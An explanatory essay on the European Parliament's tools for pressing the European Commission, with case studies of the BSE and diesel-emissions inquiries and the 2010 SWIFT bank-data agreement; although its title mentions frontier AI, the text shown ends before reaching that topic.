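# How the European Parliament has pressed the European Commission to act on technology risks, from mad cow disease to frontier AI

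## How the European Parliament can press the Commission

Citizens of the 27 European Union (EU) countries elect the European Parliament every five years. Its 720 members, known as MEPs, vote on most EU laws but cannot propose most of them. That right belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also enforces some EU laws itself. To get new rules on a technology, or to get the Commission to use existing ones, MEPs have to persuade or pressure it. They have done so for some thirty years, over mad cow disease, cheating in diesel emissions tests, mass surveillance, spyware, insecure software and, most recently, frontier AI, meaning the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time.

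MEPs can press the Commission with anything from a letter, which it may ignore, to a vote that removes every commissioner from office. MEPs often write letters but rarely come close to such a vote, so most of the pressure comes from the instruments in between.

### Who proposes, adopts and enforces EU law

The Commission drafts EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states' governments, then amend them and vote on them. Under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union, the two can adopt a law only on the basis of a Commission proposal, except where the treaties provide otherwise. The Commission's 27 commissioners, one from each member state, serve five-year terms at the head of a large civil service. They must work independently and may not seek or take instructions from any government or other institution, including the Parliament, so MEPs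 cannot order the Commission to draft a law.

For most subjects, the EU makes laws through the ordinary legislative procedure, set out in Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU). The Commission sends its proposal to the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament adopts a position, and if the Council approves it, the law passes in that wording. If the Council prefers a different text, the Parliament has three months to accept, reject or amend it. If the two still disagree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side has six weeks to agree on a joint text, and the proposal lapses if it fails. In practice, negotiators settle most laws earlier, in closed meetings of the three institutions called trilogues. The Parliament's chief negotiator in trilogues is the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts its text on the proposal.

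Once a law is in force, the Commission oversees how member states apply it and can take a government to the EU's Court of Justice. National authorities do most of the daily enforcement. In a few fields, such as competition law and the AI Act's rules for the largest AI models, the Commission supervises companies directly. MEPs can therefore press the Commission to enforce existing laws as well as propose new ones.

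The Parliament may draft laws itself on a few subjects, such as the election and status of its own members, the EU's Ombudsman and its own right of inquiry. It still needs the Council's agreement on these, and also the Commission's for the right of inquiry.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

Three sets of rules govern how the European Parliament can press the Commission. The *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* contains the basic powers. Under its Article 231, the Parliament decides by more than half of the votes cast unless another article requires more. The Rules of Procedure, in their July 2025 edition (European Parliament, 2025), set out who may start each procedure. A Framework Agreement between the Parliament and the Commission, revised in 2026, adds most of the deadlines. The European Parliament's *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement* (2026)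 contains the full text.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Who can use it, or what majority | What the Commission owes, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | None | Any MEP | Nothing |
| Written question | Article 230 TFEU | Any MEP, committee or political group | An answer within six weeks, or three for a priority question |
| Oral question | Article 230 TFEU | A committee, a political group or a twentieth of all MEPs | An answer in the full chamber, after at least a week's notice |
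| Hearing | Framework Agreement | A committee's invitation | A commissioner's attendance, barring good reasons |
| Own-initiative resolution | Rules of Procedure, Framework Agreement | Majority of votes cast | A written account of its response within three months |
| Legislative-initiative request | Article 225 TFEU | Majority of all MEPs (361) | A reply within three months, then a proposal within a year or in the next annual programme, or reasons for refusing |
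| Committee of inquiry | Article 226 TFEU | Request by a quarter of all MEPs (180), then a vote | Cooperation with the inquiry; no deadline for acting on its findings |
| Budget and discharge | Articles 314 and 319 TFEU | Majority of all MEPs to amend the budget; majority of votes cast for discharge | Information, and steps to meet MEPs' observations |
| Amending a proposed law | Article 294 TFEU | Majority of votes cast at first reading; of all MEPs at second | An opinion on second-reading amendments |
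| Consent to an international agreement | Article 218 TFEU | Majority of votes cast | Full information at every stage of the talks |
| Censure | Article 234 TFEU | Two-thirds of votes cast, and a majority of all MEPs | Resignation of all commissioners |

A letter from MEPs has no legal status. Under the revised Framework Agreement, the Commission must answer a committee's written request for information in time for the committee to use the answer, but it has no such duty towards MEPs who write in their own names. Still, the Commission has a practical reason to reply if the signatories negotiated the law in question or will negotiate the next one, and a published letter can also draw press coverage.

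The Commission has a treaty duty to answer written questions, which any MEP can submit. It has six weeks to reply, or three if the MEP has marked the question as a priority, which each MEP may do once a month (European Parliament, 2026). Under criteria annexed to the Parliament's rules, a question may not exceed 200 words or contain more than three sub-questions (European Parliament, 2025), and the Parliament's staff will not normally forward one that repeats a question answered in the previous six months. The answer can be brief and evasive, but it puts the Commission's position on the record, with a date, so MEPs can judge its later conduct against that position.

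Political groups and committees can put oral questions to the Commission for debate in the full chamber. The Conference of Presidents, made up of the Parliament's president and the leaders of its political groups, decides which questions reach the agenda, and a question not placed on the agenda within three months lapses (European Parliament, 2025). After the debate, MEPs may vote on a resolution. The major interpellation is a heavier form of written question. If the Commission has not answered one within six weeks, its author can have it placed on the agenda for debate (European Parliament, 2025).

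In a hearing, MEPs question a commissioner face to face. The revised agreement obliges commissioners to attend committee meetings when invited, unless they have "duly justified reasons" not to, and to agree a yearly schedule of appearances with the committee chairs. If the committee has not explicitly asked for the commissioner, the Commission may send a senior official who can give substantive answers. Hearings matter most before a new Commission takes office. The Parliament elects the Commission's president by a majority of all MEPs, its committees question each candidate commissioner, and it then votes on the commissioners as a body. Candidates make promises at this stage that they would have less reason to make later, and the Parliament's rules provide for MEPs to monitor those promises.

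An own-initiative resolution is a non-binding text on a subject the Parliament chooses. The treaties do not require the Commission to respond, but the Framework Agreement requires it to report in writing within three months on what it has done about each specific request, including those it has declined. The Commission may take a fourth month if a request needs more work, and MEPs may ask for a faster reply if the matter is urgent. Although a resolution obliges the Commission only to explain itself, it also shows how the Parliament is likely to vote on a later proposal, which the Commission needs to know before drafting one.

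#### Requests for a law

Article 225 gives the Parliament the nearest thing it has to a right of initiative. MEPs gained this power with the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. They can ask the Commission to propose a law if a majority of all members vote for the request, so absences and abstentions in effect count as votes against. If the Commission declines, it must give its reasons. The Council has a matching right under Article 241, which it can use by a simple majority of its members.

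Under the Framework Agreement, the committee in charge tells the Commission that it is preparing a request and invites it to discuss the draft. Parliament sends the request with a report on why the EU needs the law and what burdens and costs it would bring. The Commission replies within three months in a formal communication. It then has a year to make a proposal, unless it includes the proposal in the following year's work programme, its annual list of planned initiatives. If it refuses, it must explain why in detail and, where appropriate, set out alternatives. Since the 2026 revision, MEPs can use the same procedure to ask the Commission to amend or repeal a law. *New Parliament-Commission Framework Agreement* (Wahl, 2026) calls this a negative right of initiative.

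#### Committees of inquiry

A quarter of all MEPs can ask for a temporary committee to investigate alleged breaches of EU law, or maladministration in applying it. The full Parliament then votes on whether to set one up. The committee can send missions to member states, request documents and expert reports, hear officials and invite witnesses, but it cannot examine facts that are part of an ongoing court case. It has 12 months, which MEPs may extend twice by three months (European Parliament, 2025), and it dissolves when it submits its report.

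The committee can only invite witnesses, and nobody has to testify under oath. If a witness declines, the committee can only record the refusal. It cannot summon or fine anyone. Many national parliaments can do both, so the European Parliament's power looks weak by comparison, although refusing may still embarrass a company or a minister.

This weakness comes from the detailed rules of inquiry, which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission set together in 1995. Article 226 lets the Parliament write new rules, but only if the Council and the Commission both consent. The Parliament adopted texts on a stronger regulation in May 2012 and April 2014 (European Parliament, 2025). The draft would have repealed the 1995 rules and given committees the powers they found "indispensable" to their task (copy on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications portal). The Council, whose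 member governments are among the most likely targets of an inquiry, would not negotiate. MEPs were still complaining about this in 2022, and the Parliament's 2025 rules are still based on the 1995 decision.

#### Votes that bind

The remaining instruments do not depend on the Commission's goodwill. The Parliament and the Council set the EU's annual budget together, and MEPs can add money for a purpose they support, such as more staff for an enforcement office, or cut money from one they oppose. They can also create pilot projects, which are small temporary schemes that test an idea before any law exists. If the Parliament asks, the revised Framework Agreement requires the Commission to help design a pilot project that accompanies an Article 225 request. Each year, on the Council's recommendation, MEPs also decide whether to grant discharge, which means approving how the Commission carried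 out a past budget. The Commission must give the responsible committee the information it needs. Refusing discharge has no automatic legal effect, but it can do political damage. The Parliament refused discharge for the 1996 accounts in December 1998, and Jacques Santer's Commission resigned three months later.

Amending a proposed law gives MEPs much more influence over detail, because the law cannot pass against their will. But they have nothing to amend until the Commission makes a proposal, and the Commission can still influence the text afterwards. If it gives a negative opinion on an amendment at second reading, the Council can accept that amendment only unanimously, instead of by a qualified majority, normally 55 percent of member states with 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission may also alter its proposal until the Council has acted, and it has claimed the right to withdraw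 one. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026), the Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's withdrawal of a proposal on patents essential to technical standards, arguing that the decision upset the balance between the institutions.

The Commission negotiates most agreements with other countries and the Council concludes them, but most important agreements first need the Parliament's consent. The Parliament can approve or reject an agreement but cannot amend it. Because a rejection stops the agreement, MEPs have some influence during the talks, when negotiators prefer to avoid a text the Parliament will reject. The treaty also allows the Council to apply an agreement provisionally before the Parliament has voted, so MEPs can end up voting on an agreement already in operation. In the 2026 revision the Commission undertook to propose a timetable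 that normally leaves time for the vote.

Censure is the Parliament's strongest and bluntest power. MEPs vote openly, at least three days after the motion is tabled. If it passes, all the commissioners must resign, although they handle current business until they are replaced. The Santer Commission survived a censure vote in January 1999 but resigned that March rather than face another, after independent experts had reported on fraud and mismanagement. The Parliament cannot dismiss a single commissioner. It can ask the Commission's president to withdraw confidence in one, and the president must then either require that person to resign or explain the refusal to MEPs at their next session. Because censure needs two-thirds of the votes and removes all 27 commissioners, it is a poor way to win a single regulation, and in a dispute over technology it is useful mainly as a threat.

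### The promise of 2019 and the agreement of 2026

For years MEPs' chief complaint was that the Commission could turn down an Article 225 request with few consequences. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for Commission president, promised that her Commission would respond with a legislative act whenever a majority of all MEPs adopted such a request. The act would have to respect proportionality (the EU does no more than it needs to) and subsidiarity (the EU acts only where member states could not do the job as well alone), and meet the EU's standards for better law-making. The Parliament elected her that month with 383 votes, nine more than she needed.

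Von der Leyen's promise went further than the treaty, which requires the Commission only to give reasons if it does not make a proposal. But she did not commit to proposing the law that MEPs had described or to meeting a deadline, and the Commission could cite any of her three conditions to justify a narrower text. The promise was also a political commitment by a candidate, so no court could enforce it.

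In June 2022 MEPs voted by 420 to 117, with 35 abstentions, for a resolution demanding a general and direct right to propose laws. The European Parliament's *Parliament's right of initiative* summarises its main points. MEPs argued that the Parliament is the only EU institution that citizens elect directly, yet lacks a power that national parliaments usually have. They also complained that between 2011 and 2019 the Commission had not answered most of their requests with an appropriate proposal, and that it had generally missed its deadlines. MEPs would let the Commission keep a parallel right, or even a monopoly in matters such as the budget, and the Council could gain a direct right in a few defined areas. Meanwhile they expected von der Leyen to keep her promise and asked for a revision of the 2010 Framework Agreement.

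There is a case against giving Parliament a direct right to propose laws. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for debate on constitutional law, argues that Article 225 "works fairly well", with the Commission willing to fit a version of what MEPs want into its programme. But MEPs and the Commission tend to disagree about whether that version resembles the request. Another argument is that the Commission's monopoly on proposing laws keeps Parliament and the Council in balance, since the Council has a similar indirect right. A direct right would also need a change to the treaties, which every member state would have to ratify, and that has not happened.

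Von der Leyen and Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, agreed the principles for revising the Framework Agreement in October 2024, including better follow-up of Article 225 requests (joint statement, European Commission, 2024). Negotiators reached a deal in September 2025, and the Parliament approved it in March 2026 by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions (European Parliament, *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission*, 2026). The two presidents signed it on 28 April 2026 (European Commission, *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership*, 2026).

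The gain for MEPs is modest. The 2010 agreement already contained the three-month and one-year deadlines that the Commission had been missing, and the new text repeats them. The additions mostly require the Commission to explain itself. It may have to account for its plans in the full chamber, and must update MEPs on its preparations if they ask, but it can still refuse their requests. In its announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership*, the Commission says it will continue to follow up on MEPs' requests, with much the same conditions as in 2019. Sven Simon, the German MEP who steered the text through the Parliament, called it a success but conceded that it "does not fix the shortcomings of the Treaties".

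In a draft letter of February 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) objected that the Commission was treating the Parliament better under Article 225 than it treats the Council under Article 241, particularly by offering technical help with pilot projects. The Council also opposed the new terms on provisional application and reserved the right to go to court. These objections suggest that the governments thought the new agreement would shift some influence to the Parliament, though the Council had also objected to the older agreement.

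### Telling influence from coincidence

A law that follows a resolution may not have been caused by it. The Parliament sends the Commission requests on nearly every subject it regulates, so almost any proposal the Commission makes will follow some vote by MEPs. Judging whether MEPs made a difference requires answering four questions.

A request for a ban, a licence or a named duty by a given date can plainly succeed or fail, but nearly any later measure would satisfy a call to "address" a risk. A request under Article 225 with the text of a law attached is also stronger evidence of pressure than a line deep inside a long resolution on another subject.

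The Commission's work programmes, its public consultations and an incoming president's political guidelines are all dated, so they can show whether the Commission had already planned a measure. If the measure appears in one of them before MEPs voted, the Parliament endorsed an existing plan and at most sped it up or changed it. The order of public events can still mislead, because officials often know months ahead what a committee is drafting and may announce a measure early to meet a demand they expect.

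The success of a request from the Parliament depends partly on how closely the result matches it. The Commission can answer a call for a binding law with a non-binding recommendation, or propose a law that leaves out the part MEPs cared about. If the Parliament then restores that part by amendment, more of the credit belongs to its legislative power than to the earlier request. Timing also matters, since a measure that arrives five years late may match the wording of the request but fail to address the problem.

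Others besides the Parliament can press the Commission to act. National governments can ask it for a law through the Council, courts can strike down an existing one, and a newspaper scandal can push all the EU institutions to act at once. Companies sometimes want EU rules to avoid 27 national ones. Where several of these pushed the same way, the Parliament's influence is hard to isolate. The evidence for that influence is strongest where the Commission first refused to act, no one else with power was asking it to, and it changed course after MEPs used a vote it could not ignore.

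## Two committees of inquiry: mad cow disease and diesel emissions

Two of the Parliament's committees of inquiry have examined how the Commission handled an industry that endangered public health. The first, in 1996 and 1997, investigated mad cow disease, and the second, in 2016 and 2017, investigated diesel cars that polluted far more on the road than in official tests. Both times MEPs concluded that the Commission had put an industry's interests ahead of people's health. They threatened to dismiss the Commission only in the first case, so comparing the two offers a rough test of what such a threat adds to an inquiry.

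### How cattle feed spread the disease

Pathologists in England first identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle and always kills them. Cattle do not normally catch it from one another. Based on the evidence they had, scientists believed cattle contracted it by eating feed that contained the infectious agent, an abnormal protein called a prion.

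Rendering plants cook the parts of farm animals that people do not eat, draw off the fat and dry the rest into meat and bone meal, which feed makers mixed into cattle rations for protein. By December 1987 investigators had identified this meal as the most probable cause of mad cow disease, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No 19/98* (1998), an audit of EU spending on the crisis. British rations contained a high proportion of material from sheep infected with scrapie, a related brain disease. British plants had also changed their processes around 1980, partly by lowering the temperature, and cooking no longer destroyed the infectious agent. The plants then processed infected cattle too, and the meal spread the disease to new herds.

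Britain banned feeding such protein to cattle in July 1988, but traces of it kept getting into cattle feed. About 36,000 cattle born after the ban developed BSE. The British authorities later acknowledged that the ban took full effect only in August 1996, when they made it illegal to keep the meal on any premises that held livestock feed. The Commission banned feeding mammalian protein to cattle throughout the EU in June 1994, six years after Britain.

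On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE might be linked to a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. The Commission banned exports of British beef a week later. By July 1998 doctors had counted 28 definite or probable cases of the variant, all but one in the United Kingdom. Europeans ate over 500,000 tonnes less beef in 1996 than in 1995, and the EU spent 2.1 billion ecu (the forerunner of the euro) on BSE measures in two years.

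### The inquiry and the threat of censure

The Parliament set up its committee on 18 July 1996. It heard commissioners, officials, scientists and national representatives. It was the first inquiry committee to complete its work (Mann, 1997, *Euro MPs pull no punches in BSE inquiry*). MEPs put most of the blame on Britain, whose agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, refused to testify. They called his refusal a breach of EU law, according to The Irish Times' *MEPs to debate way the BSE crisis was handled*.

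They also blamed the Commission for playing down the disease over the years. It had carried out no BSE inspections in the United Kingdom between June 1990 and May 1994, although the British epidemic peaked during that time. Its controls on meat and bone meal did not work, nor did its decision-making. Part of the trouble was that the agriculture department, which managed the beef market, also controlled scientific committees that advised on food.

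Some committee members wanted more than a critical report and proposed a "conditional censure", under which the Parliament would dismiss the Commission unless it carried out the main recommendations. MEPs can censure the Commission at any time and over any part of its work, according to EPRS (2024), the Parliament's research service, but the treaty does not provide for a conditional version. The Commission argued that MEPs had no right to force specific policies on it in this way. The committee voted 16 to 13 to drop the idea, The Irish Times reported in *MEPs' censure of Commission avoided*.

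The full Parliament then brought it back as a political warning. On 19 February 1997 MEPs adopted a resolution by 422 votes to 49, with 48 abstentions, that postponed their verdict on the Commission until November. Pauline Green, who led the Socialists, the largest group, said they would table a motion of no confidence if the reforms promised by the Commission's president, Jacques Santer, turned out not to be real, according to RFE/RL's *EU* (1997), a report by the US-funded broadcaster. But Green opposed immediate dismissal, arguing that it would cause months of institutional crisis and do nothing for people's health. The Christian Democrats' leader, Wilfried Martens, also preferred reform to replacing the whole Commission, as European Voice (1997), a Brussels weekly, reported.

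José Happart, a Belgian Socialist, forced a vote on immediate censure anyway. European Voice (1997) reported that the motion won 118 votes, with 326 against and 15 abstentions. That was about a quarter of the votes cast, far short of the required two-thirds. A vote in November could have succeeded only if both large groups had changed sides, and Green had publicly said hers might.

### What the Commission changed, and why

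Santer had begun to make concessions before the vote. In mid-January, when the committee's criticisms were already public, European Voice (1997) reported that he planned to shift responsibilities inside the Commission to prevent a motion of no confidence. Agriculture Commissioner Franz Fischler lost responsibility for food safety and the scientific committees to Emma Bonino, the commissioner for consumer policy. Santer also promised a new agency in Ireland to handle all veterinary inspections, according to The Independent. The Irish Times' *Commission will respond to BSE inquiry, says Santer* reported that he described the inspection plans as a rapid response to the inquiry's recommendations.

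The Parliament set up a second committee in April 1997 to check on progress. The Commission sent it several reports, the last a 114-page document in October. By then the Commission had opened up the work of its secretive scientific committees and announced 100 more inspectors, according to The Irish Times' *Procedures are reformed after BSE criticism*. In November, 16 months after the Parliament created the first inquiry, the second committee concluded that the Commission had acted on most of the recommendations, and MEPs let the threat lapse.

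Some of the response to BSE was not due to MEPs. The Commission had banned British beef exports, and the EU had begun paying for emergency measures, before the committee of inquiry existed. MEPs probably did not come up with the idea of reorganising the scientific committees either, but they made it urgent. Consumers had been avoiding beef since March 1996, which gave the Commission a commercial reason to restore their trust, yet it offered to move the scientific committees only ten months later, when MEPs were discussing whether to dismiss it.

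The reforms did not make governments obey the rules. The European Court of Auditors noted in 1998 that recent inspections had found breaches of the rules on animal feed and on the treatment of meat and bone meal. The Commission had legal proceedings open against 13 of the 15 member states.

They also left scientific advice inside the Commission. Moving it out took several more years and another scare in 1999, when Belgian authorities found dioxins, which are toxic industrial by-products, in chickens and eggs. In January 2000 a new Commission under Romano Prodi published a White Paper, or policy plan, that proposed an independent food authority. A committee report by the European Parliament (2000) responded to it that October. The Parliament and the Council adopted the founding law of the European Food Safety Authority in January 2002. The authority assesses risks, and the Commission and the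 governments decide what to do about them. The 1997 inquiry had helped to establish that the officials who manage a market should not also control the scientists who judge its safety. But the Commission itself proposed the authority, and by then it no longer faced a threat of censure.

### Cars that recognised the test

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the EU, one national authority has to approve it, and the approval then holds in every member state. Until 2017 the authorities measured a car's emissions only in a laboratory. The car ran on rollers through a fixed cycle of low speeds and light engine loads, at 20 to 30 °C. Regulators had last updated the cycle in 1997. Engineers knew the cycle in advance and could program a car to recognise it.

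A defeat device, in its simplest form, is software that turns a vehicle's emission controls fully on when it detects a test and turns them down on the road. A manufacturer that runs the controls at full strength only in the laboratory can save fuel or use cheaper parts. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting such software to diesel cars, which in normal driving emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit. These gases irritate the lungs and help to form ozone.

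Regulation 715/2007 on car emissions defines a defeat device as any element of a car's design that senses temperature, speed or another parameter and uses it to weaken the emission controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. This covers more than software that recognises a test. The regulation bans defeat devices but allows exceptions, most importantly to protect the engine from damage. Nearly all carmakers told the inquiry that they relied on the exceptions. Some cars weakened their controls outside a "thermal window" close to the test temperatures, while others did so once the engine had been running for about as long as the test lasts. The committee thought that engine protection rarely justified the thermal windows, but left it to national investigators and courts to decide which practices were illegal.

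The gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond Volkswagen. The European Parliament's *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found it in the vast majority of diesel cars. In tests by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, average nitrogen oxide emissions on the road were two to four times the legal limit, and up to 14 times the limit in some stretches of driving. The limit fell to 80 milligrams per kilometre in 2014 and 2015, but road emissions had hardly changed in 15 years. The committee concluded that carmakers could have met the limits on the road with technology already on sale, and that some had chosen not to for economic reasons.

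### What the Commission and governments knew

The Parliament voted for an inquiry on 17 December 2015. The 45-member committee, known as EMIS, first met on 2 March 2016. It held 47 hearings with 64 witnesses and adopted its report on 28 February 2017.

The committee of inquiry found that the Commission and national authorities had known about the gap between test and road emissions since 2004 or 2005, when the Commission was preparing the 2007 regulation. The regulation required the Commission to adapt the tests if they no longer reflected real driving. In November 2010 a Commission workshop concluded that a road test, using portable equipment fixed to the car, should be ready for adoption by the end of 2012. A committee of national officials approved the first part of the test only in May 2015, for use from 2017. The Commission's departments argued among themselves. In November 2014 the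 head of its environment department warned his counterpart for industry that the Commission would appear to be "remaining passive facing the evidence on car emissions".

MEPs traced the delay to several causes. Representatives of car manufacturers and their suppliers made up more than half of the expert group that designed the road test, and they kept reopening points the group had settled. Governments including those of Italy, Spain and France held up a vote on the first package. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Commission and the governments also wanted to spare the industry new costs. The committee classed the Commission's failure to update the test in time as maladministration, meaning poor administration that is not necessarily illegal.

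The evidence that anyone in authority knew about illegal software is weaker. The committee found that regulators generally blamed the gap on an outdated test and did not suspect defeat devices in European cars. But in April 2012 the Joint Research Centre reported by email that a diesel car it was testing met the limits only between 20 and 30 °C. An official in the Commission's industry department replied that this was "a clear case of 'hard' cycle beating". Nobody followed it up, and the department's senior managers told MEPs that nobody had informed them. A year later the centre raised the possibility of defeat strategies in a published report. The committee remarked that "evidence cannot be found unless it is sought", and found that no authority in the EU had looked for defeat devices before September 2015.

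GUE/NGL, the Parliament's left-wing group, went further and said that the Commission and the governments had known about cheating since 2013. The committee's evidence supports the lesser charge that officials had grounds for suspicion and did not investigate. The Commission rejected that charge too. In its formal reply to the inquiry's recommendations, *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution of 4 April 2017* (2017), it maintained that the centre's 2011 and 2013 reports had raised no specific concerns about defeat devices. The reply did not mention the 2012 email.

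In some of its harshest language, the committee accused the Commission of deliberately delaying documents so that MEPs could not use them when they questioned former commissioners. The Commission said the delays arose because it had to consult third parties and agree new terms for confidential papers, since this was the first such inquiry in ten years.

### Who deserves the credit for Regulation 2018/858

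In May 2018 the EU adopted Regulation 2018/858, which changed how it approves and checks cars. It allows the Commission to test cars already on the market and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. Before this, only national authorities could penalise carmakers, and none had fined one over the emissions affair by the time the committee reported.

The Commission had proposed both powers on 27 January 2016, five weeks before the committee of inquiry first met. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) lists a public consultation in 2010 and a review in 2013 that made changes to the approval system a priority. Within a week of the Volkswagen revelations, the Commission announced that it would strengthen the system. MEPs passed their first resolution on the subject a month later, on 27 October 2015.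 Bourguignon (2018), of the Parliament's research service, likewise attributes the proposal to earlier preparations and the Volkswagen case. The American regulators who exposed Volkswagen did more than MEPs to bring about the proposal.

The Parliament had more influence on the law's passage. Its negotiators started from a committee report with 333 amendments, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's proceedings* (2017). The regulation requires each member state to test at least one car for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, and at least five in total. The Commission's proposal had called for regular checks but set no number, so the Parliament and the Council must have added this minimum. It is hard to tell which of them pushed for it, because the text that MEPs approved in April 2018, by 547 votes to 83, was already a deal with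 the Council (European Parliament, 2018).

The inquiry committee had called for an EU agency to oversee road transport, according to a European Parliament press release (2017), but the final law did not create one.

A decision made outside the ordinary legislative procedure suggests what governments might have done to the 2018 regulation if MEPs had not shared control of it. In October 2015 national officials decided how far cars could exceed the emissions limit in the new road test. The Commission suggested a multiple towards the lower end of a range from 1.6 to 2.2 for the first phase, but the officials chose 2.1, which let cars emit 168 milligrams per kilometre under a nominal limit of 80. MEPs could veto this decision but not amend it, and in February 2016 they voted against a veto by 323 to 317. The Council did need the Parliament's agreement for the 2018 regulation, and the Commission's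 fines survived.

The inquiry gave the Commission an ally against the governments. In its 2017 reply, the Commission repeatedly thanked the committee for supporting its proposal and wrote that the committee's work had helped to show why the changes mattered. The thanks were partly courtesy, but the Commission also urged the Parliament and the Council to keep the fines as strong as it had proposed, so it evidently saw a risk that the two institutions would weaken them.

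The inquiry's clearest effect may have been on enforcement. In December 2016, nine months into the committee's work, the Commission opened legal proceedings against seven member states, among them Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, for disregarding the approval rules. In January 2017 it published guidance on detecting defeat devices. MEPs had spent months asking why it had done neither. National investigations had also produced new evidence by then, so the Commission might have acted without the inquiry, though perhaps later.

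### With and without a threat of dismissal

In both cases, MEPs made a similar request for the Commission to reorganise its responsibilities. In 1997 they wanted food safety separated from the department that looked after the beef market, and Santer moved it within months. In 2017 they asked the Commission to put air quality and vehicle emissions under a single commissioner. The Commission answered in one sentence that its internal organisation was a matter for its president. Santer's Commission did not have to reorganise either, but it faced a deadline and possible dismissal. The Commission of 2017 only had to report back on the recommendations after 18 months.

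The two cases differed in more than the threat of censure. People had died of the human form of BSE and shoppers had stopped buying beef, whereas deaths from diesel fumes are hard to trace to any one car. The Commission managed the beef market directly, but national authorities approved and policed cars, so there was less reason to hold the Commission solely responsible for diesel emissions. MEPs also had less need for a threat in 2017, because no new law on car approval could pass without them. In 1997 they had little say over farm laws, and censure was almost their only strong power.

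MEPs had threatened Santer's Commission even though it took office in 1995, after the four years without inspections in Britain. They could therefore have threatened the commissioners of 2017 over their predecessors' failures too. A more awkward obstacle was the Parliament's own president, Antonio Tajani. He had been commissioner for industry while the road test fell behind schedule, and he became president in January 2017, a month before the committee adopted its report. The committee stopped short of blaming him.

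## Bank data and mass surveillance: the SWIFT agreement, 2010 to 2015

MEPs can refuse consent to an international agreement much more easily than they can censure the Commission. In February 2010 they refused consent to a deal that gave the United States access to European bank data, which blocked it. In 2013 they wanted the Commission to suspend the replacement deal, but they could only pass a non-binding resolution. Both votes concerned the same American programme, so comparing them helps show what difference a binding vote makes.

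### How the US Treasury obtained European payment data

Banks in different countries arrange payments by sending each other messages, mostly through SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, does not hold or move money. Around 2010 it carried the messages for roughly 80 percent of international transactions, according to *SWIFT agreement implementation not respecting data protection safeguards* (2011), an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A message can include the payer's and recipient's names, addresses, account numbers and national identification numbers.

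The US Treasury began collecting these messages shortly after 11 September 2001, under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT kept all its messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States, and the Treasury issued binding orders for data on the American one. This also gave it data on payments between Europeans. The orders covered messages in bulk, and Treasury analysts then searched them for people they linked to terrorism.

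American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. The Treasury responded in 2007 by publishing undertakings on how it would handle the data. An independent person appointed by the Commission reported twice that the Americans were complying. MEPs had no vote on this arrangement.

From 1 January 2010, SWIFT processed messages in two separate zones, one European and one American, and stopped copying them all to the United States. The Treasury could no longer use American orders alone to obtain messages stored only in Europe, so it needed an agreement with the EU.

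### The refusal of February 2010

MEPs had set out their conditions in September 2009, during the talks. They wanted the agreement to exclude large files of transactions within the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the scheme for euro transfers between European banks. They also asked for full access to the negotiating documents.

According to Greens/EFA (2010), the Parliament's Green group, the EU's governments approved an interim agreement in the Council on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the Parliament a say over such agreements. It took effect on 1 February 2010, ten days before MEPs voted on it, and was to run for nine months. But to conclude it formally, the EU now needed the Parliament's consent.

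US Vice-President Joe Biden, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner all contacted MEPs in the days before the vote to stress "the importance of this agreement to our mutual security", according to a BBC report reposted by the blog Newsbuz (2010). Two groups on the right, the European People's Party and the European Conservatives and Reformists, proposed a postponement but lost by 290 votes to 305 (Statewatch, *European Parliament votes down SWIFT agreement with the USA*). MEPs then refused consent on 11 February by 378 votes to 196, with 31 abstentions. This left the agreement with no legal effect, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote, *EU/USA agreement* (2010). MEPs asked the Commission to start work at once on a long-term replacement.

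The Commission would have had to negotiate again anyway, because the interim agreement was due to expire that autumn, but the refusal led to a second agreement sooner and changed some of its terms. The Commission asked the Council for permission to negotiate on 24 March. MEPs passed a resolution setting out their conditions on 5 May, six days before the Council authorised the talks, so the negotiators knew what the Parliament wanted before they began. The two sides signed a new text on 28 June, MEPs approved it on 8 July by 484 votes to 109, and it entered into force on 1 August, less than six months after the refusal.

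### What the second agreement changed

Under the agreement annexed to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010), the US Treasury must send Europol, the EU's police agency, a copy of each request for SWIFT data. Europol checks whether the request identifies the data as clearly as possible, shows why the Treasury needs them, is as narrow as possible and leaves out SEPA transfers. The request binds SWIFT only once Europol has confirmed all this.

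Separate rules apply once the US Treasury has the data. Analysts may search for someone only if they already have evidence linking that person to terrorism, and they must log the search. The agreement bans data mining, and the Treasury must delete within five years any messages that no search has extracted. Independent overseers can watch searches as they happen and block any that break the rules. The Commission appoints one of the overseers, subject to American agreement and security clearance.

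The provisions on redress are weaker than they look. Anyone may ask their national data protection authority to check whether the Treasury has respected their rights, and may ask for wrong data to be corrected or deleted. The agreement also says that people of any nationality can seek redress in court under US law. But another article says that the agreement creates no rights for any person, so a European who sues has to rely on American statutes that already existed. The Treasury must publish general information about the programme on its website, but it does not have to tell people that analysts have looked at their payments, so few would know they had grounds to complain.

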